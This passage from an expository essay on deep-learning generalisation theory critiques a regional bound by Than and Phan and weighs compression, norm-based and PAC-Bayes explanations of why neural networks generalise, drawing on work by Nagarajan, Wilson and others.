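If the 1.28 million training images were spread evenly over the regions, the terms after the training error would add up to 26 percentage points.

Than and Phan tried three choices of central points: random points in the space of pixel values, random points in the feature space of a trained ResNet-18, and the centres of clusters in the ImageNet validation set. The table gives some of the results for convolutional networks, in per cent.

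| Network | Training error | Test error | Bound, random pixels | Bound, ResNet-18 features | Bound, clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, first version | 13.1 | 23.9 | 49.8 | 45.1 | 39.6 |
| VGG-19 | 16.1 | 27.6 | 52.8 | 48.1 | 42.6 |
| DenseNet-201 | 9.8 | 23.1 | 46.5 | 41.8 | 36.3 |
| ConvNeXt Large | 3.8 | 15.6 | 40.5 | 35.8 | 30.3 |

The bound equals the training error plus a constant, which is 36.7 points for random pixels, 32.0 for the ResNet-18 features and 26.5 for the clusters. The constant depends on where the images lie, but not on their labels or the network.

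The formula contradicts the random-label experiment, in which an Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels on ImageNet, a training error of 4.8%. With the same regions, the formula would limit the network's true error to 41.5% for random pixels or 31.3% for the clusters, but its actual error was 99.9%. The theorem requires only independent draws and a bounded loss. Both conditions hold for random labels, so the theorem cannot be correct as stated. The compression bounds pass the same test. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the labels of CIFAR-10, all their bounds rose to 100%.

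One step of the proof wrongly treats the network as fixed in advance and the training images in each region as fresh, independent draws, even though the network was trained to fit those images. This is the same error as applying Hoeffding's inequality to the training set, made within each region.

Than and Phan also derive a more detailed bound that includes the network's error in each region. Across their networks, this bound had a 0.99 correlation with the test error. However, they estimated the regional errors on the validation images, so the bound already included the network's errors on held-out data. When they instead used the training set to estimate the terms other than the training error, the correlation between those terms and the test error fell from 0.99 to 0.79, about the same as for the training error alone.

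A held-out test can still give a valid guarantee for an unmodified network. ImageNet's 50,000 validation images determine the true error to within 0.6 percentage points at 95% confidence. For the ResNet-50 in the table, this gives an upper limit of 24.5% on its true error, provided nobody used those images to select the network.

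## Whether a tighter bound would explain generalisation

Testing a ResNet-50 on held-out ImageNet images bounds its error at 24.5%, which is tighter than any bound proved from its weights. But the test does not explain why the network classifies new images well. A tighter norm-based bound may therefore not explain it either, and researchers disagree about what would.

### The argument from held-out data

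Nagarajan distinguishes three reasons for wanting a bound: to explain why a network generalises, to predict how well it will do, and to improve training. A held-out test is excellent for prediction, but it only shows that the network does well on new images. An explanation would show how training produced such a network without using those images.

Nagarajan also describes a way to predict test error without held-out labels. He trains two networks separately and counts how often they disagree on unlabelled images. For ResNet18 networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the average test error was 33.6% and the average disagreement was 34.8%. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 67.9% and 69.5%. He proves that the two averages are equal if the networks are jointly calibrated, meaning that among images where a share $q$ of the networks votes for a class, that class is correct with frequency $q$.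 The method cannot explain why some networks are accurate, because it works for both accurate and inaccurate ones.

Tightness is therefore not enough for an explanation, but it still matters. A bound of $10^{10}$ also holds for a network that gets every image wrong, so we cannot deduce a low error from it. Nagarajan, however, would accept a ridiculously large bound if it rose and fell with the generalisation gap, and he considers the right dependence on training set size especially important.

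He suggests excluding held-out tests by requiring that an explanation use no more information than the learner had. This rule is too weak on its own, because a PAC-Bayes bound whose prior comes from part of the training set satisfies it even when the bound is little more than a held-out test on the rest. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that such a bound explains only the step from the prior to the final network, which may involve almost no learning. We also have to ask what the terms in a bound measure.

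### Properties that cause a low error

The usual answer is that a bound explains generalisation if its terms describe a property that training produces and that leads to low error. Nagarajan describes the norm-based approach this way. Researchers train networks and look for a property such as small norms, then prove that every network with this property has a small generalisation gap. They leave why training produces the property to optimisation theory.

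A norm-based bound shows that a network with small enough norms will have a small gap between training and test error. This can help explain why a trained network generalises only if its norms are that small. If they are so large that the bound is vacuous, something else must account for the small gap. Even a network with small enough norms might generalise for another reason.

A correlation between norm and error does not show that the norm explains generalisation, because a training setting such as depth can affect both. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) describes two tests that come closer to identifying causes. Jiang and colleagues tested whether a measure is still informative about the generalisation gap once we know the training settings. Dziugaite and colleagues used a stronger test, checking whether a measure predicts the effect of every change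 an experimenter might make.

The most direct test would change only the norm, and two of the experiments described earlier come close. When Zhang and Louis rescaled the weights of normalised networks, the norms grew enormously and the predictions stayed the same. When Graf and colleagues limited the norms of an eleven-layer convolutional network, the bound fell by a factor of 1,800 and the test error did not change. The norm might still matter at lower values, but in these networks most of the measured norm had no effect on the error.

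### Wilson's case that standard theory is enough

Lotfi and colleagues hold that compression alone can explain many of the ways neural networks generalise. Wilson (2025), a co-author of that work, builds on it in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* to argue more broadly that a flexible model biased towards simple solutions will generalise, and that theory has covered this case for decades.

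His first premise, that the random-label experiment reveals nothing special about neural networks, is well supported. He fits a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty of $c^j w_j^2$ on the coefficient of $x^j$, where $c$ is greater than 1. If the data lie on a straight line, high powers only add to the penalty, so the fit is close to a line. If the data are pure noise, the polynomial uses as many powers as necessary to fit them. A Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model with no trained layers, can also fit CIFAR-10 with partly altered labels and still classify new images reasonably well.

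Wilson calls such a preference a soft inductive bias. An ordinary convolutional layer imposes locality and weight sharing as hard constraints. A soft version would be a fully connected layer with a penalty on weights outside the patch and on differences between the copies of a filter. Neyshabur's β-LASSO experiment supports this part of the argument, because a general preference for few weights was enough for a network to learn local connections.

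The second premise is a theorem. Before seeing the data, we give every possible network $h$ a probability $P(h)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every network then satisfies

$$\text{true error}\le\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h))+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The proof is the same as for finite classes, except that each network $h$ gets a share $P(h)$ of the failure probability instead of an equal share. The bound does not depend on the number of possible networks, so flexibility alone does not loosen it. If $P(h)$ halves for every extra bit in the network's description, the result is a compression bound.

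This bound necessarily distinguishes true labels from random ones. Random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes contain about 166,000 bits. A network that reproduces all of them almost never has a shorter description, and at that length the square root in the bound is 1.07, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Zhang and colleagues wrote that no precise formal measure was known under which these enormous networks are simple. Wilson answers that description length is such a measure.

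The third premise, that trained networks have short descriptions, is the weak one. For a network that fits all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the formula gives a limit below 1 only if the description is shorter than about 18 kilobytes. For the small Inception network, that is less than a tenth of a bit per weight. Lotfi and colleagues get descriptions this short by letting the weights move in only a few directions during training, which produces a different network from the one ordinary training would give.

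Wilson replies that networks trained in this way often perform nearly as well as the originals, and that newer bounds for large language models do not need this kind of compression. The first point fails on ImageNet, where the compressed network misclassified roughly three quarters of its training images. Wilson also cites a bound of 16.6% on CIFAR-10 as surprisingly tight, but it uses a prior trained on part of the data. Without such a prior, the bound is 58.2%.

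Zhou and colleagues say a convincing result would be an ImageNet network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy, compressed to 30 kilobytes. The PAC-Bayes formula would then limit the error to about 32%, compared with its test error of 30%. Lotfi and colleagues have come close to this size, at 46 kilobytes, but not to this accuracy.

Even a bound that tight would not explain why training finds networks with short descriptions. Wilson suggests that solutions that generalise well fill a much larger volume of weight space than those that do not. He cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until the training loss was low, and the resulting networks generalised competitively. Lotfi and colleagues also obtained nearly the same bound for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 whether they used small random batches or the whole training set at each step (74.7% and 75.3%), so the randomness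 of stochastic gradient descent is probably not essential. Wilson acknowledges that it is still an open question why larger networks seem more strongly biased towards simple solutions.

### The case that the programme has failed

Nagarajan is much more pessimistic. He warns that the search for better bounds of the existing kind could be a dead end, and he doubts that "simple models generalise well" is the right way to think about large networks. The strongest form of this position is that classical bounds have failed to explain deep learning. They are far too large, they can grow as the training set grows, and on some tasks no two-sided uniform-convergence bound can work.

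The first of these claims is true of norm-based bounds for ordinary deep convolutional networks. The second is true of Nagarajan and Kolter's fully connected networks, but in the larger collection that Dziugaite and colleagues trained, most measures moved in the right direction as the training set grew. The third is a theorem about constructed tasks, and nobody has proved it for photographs. Together they make a strong case against the existing norm-based bounds, but not against every use of classical theory. Zhao takes this position, arguing that classical theory correctly identifies which classes are learnable for every source of data, but does not explain why training selects some solutions that fit the data and not others.

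Nagarajan and Wilson may be describing different parts of the same network. If Nagarajan and Kolter are right that the decision boundary is simple overall, with tiny irregularities around the training images, a compressed network could keep the simple part and lose the irregularities. A bound on the compressed network's error would then explain most of the original network's success, provided the irregularities rarely affect its predictions on new images.

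Nagarajan suggests checking this last step with unlabelled images. The original network's error is at most the simple network's error plus the rate at which the two disagree, and 10,000 fresh images are enough to estimate that rate to within 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. But this upper limit is useful only if the simple network is nearly as accurate as the original. If the simple network's error is 50% and the original's is 10%, they disagree on at least 40% of images, so the limit is at least 90%.

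### Following the test error

Zhang and Louis take a third position, which concerns how a measure behaves more than how tight it is. In their view, a good measure should move with the test error when a change in training alters the predictor, and stay the same when the predictor does. They want every new measure to be checked for three things: how it responds to the optimiser and learning rate, how it ranks datasets by difficulty, and whether it keeps drifting after the network has fitted the training data.

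These conditions are reasonable and can rule out a bad explanation, but they cannot be sufficient. The error on held-out images would meet all three, and it does not explain why a network generalises.

Zhang and Louis use a bound by Valle-Pérez and Louis as a benchmark. It depends on the probability that random weights produce a function that fits the whole training set. If that probability is $e^{-5000}$ for 50,000 images, its negative logarithm is 5,000, or 0.1 per image, which gives an error bound of about 10%. The bound is smaller for tasks that random networks solve more often. Valle-Pérez and Louis tested it on 19 architectures and five image datasets, and it followed differences in data, training-set size and architecture. But the bound applies to a network drawn at random from those that fit the data, and the calculation treats the network as a Gaussian process. It therefore cannot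 reflect the choice of optimiser or the features a network learns during training.

### Three cases

Valle-Pérez and Louis list seven requirements for a theory that predicts the error. The table applies them to three kinds of result. The first is a hypothetical measure that ranks networks correctly after every change, which no measure in the large studies did. The second is the compression bound of Lotfi and colleagues, with a prior that uses no images. The third is the theorem of Lahoti and colleagues about finding a pattern in one of many patches.

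| Requirement | Huge norm-based bound that ranks correctly | Compression bound | Theorem for an artificial task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the difficulty of the data | Assumed | Yes, for shuffled pixels and labels | One task only |
| Follows the size of the training set | Assumed | Complexity term stays flat | Yes |
| Follows differences in architecture | Assumed | Yes for type, no for size | Yes |
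| Follows the training algorithm | Assumed | Hardly tested | Partly |
| Close to the true error | No | Only for the compressed network, and loosely | Up to constants |
| Easy to compute | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proved under assumptions that hold | Yes | For the compressed network | For the artificial task |

Valle-Pérez and Louis add that how much each requirement matters depends on how the bound is used. Someone choosing an architecture needs the third, while someone deciding whether to collect more data needs the second. None of the seven requirements directly concerns causes.

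Suppose the norm-based bound were around $10^8$ and ranked every network correctly. Squaring it would leave the ranking unchanged, and neither version would guarantee anything about the error. The correct ranking would therefore be an observed regularity that the theorem does not explain. It would still be useful, because a better proof might use the same norms, and experiments could test whether changing those norms changes the error.

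The compression bound tracks some of the changes that affect generalisation. Lotfi and colleagues compared a convolutional and a fully connected network with 500,000 weights each. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional network was more compressible and had the better bound. Shuffling the pixels of the images made it much less compressible and left it with the worse bound, but did not affect the fully connected network. There are no comparable results for norm-based bounds. However, these experiments change the data or the architecture, so they do not isolate compressibility as the cause. Lotfi and colleagues claim that compressible networks generalise, but not that compressibility is necessary for generalisation.

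Zhang and Louis object that the bound's complexity term barely changes with the number of training images, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, while the compressed network's training error rises towards its test error as the training set grows. We should expect this pattern if the number of free directions is fixed, because that number largely determines the description's length. The bound explains why a network with so few free directions has a small gap between training and test error. But it takes the training error as given, so it does not explain how an ordinary network can have a small gap while fitting every training image.

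The theorem about the artificial task is the clearest evidence of a cause, because removing weight sharing greatly raises the number of examples needed while the task stays the same. One could object that the proof assumes facts about the data that the learner did not know. Nagarajan discusses this objection in a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist. The optimist replies that a learner can be lucky in the data it gets. The pessimist answers that if the learner had to discover a useful fact from examples, the explanation must include how it did so.

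Lahoti and colleagues' theorem meets both requirements. The architecture happens to suit data in which the pattern can appear in any patch, but the network still has to learn the pattern itself, and the proof shows how many examples this takes. It is still unclear whether photographs are similar enough to the artificial task. In Neyshabur's experiments on CIFAR-10, removing weight sharing lowered accuracy by only a few points.

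### Disagreements about facts and about words

Experiments could settle some of these disputes. One is whether an ordinary network can be compressed to a few kilobytes without losing much accuracy. Another is whether larger networks are more compressible. Wilson reports that some recent bounds become tighter as networks grow, whereas Lotfi and colleagues say a limitation of their bound is that it favours smaller networks, although larger ones tend to generalise better. A third is whether the irregularities that Nagarajan and Kolter found around training points also occur in convolutional networks trained on photographs.

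Other disputes are mostly about the word "explain". Wilson accepts the same random-label results as Zhang and colleagues, but considers the behaviour explained because an established theorem covers it and gives an informative bound for some large networks. This will not satisfy someone who wants to know why training finds a simple solution, which Wilson agrees is not yet understood. Similarly, people who accept Lahoti and colleagues' proof can still disagree about whether a theorem that assumes so much about the data explains generalisation or only describes a case in which it is easy.
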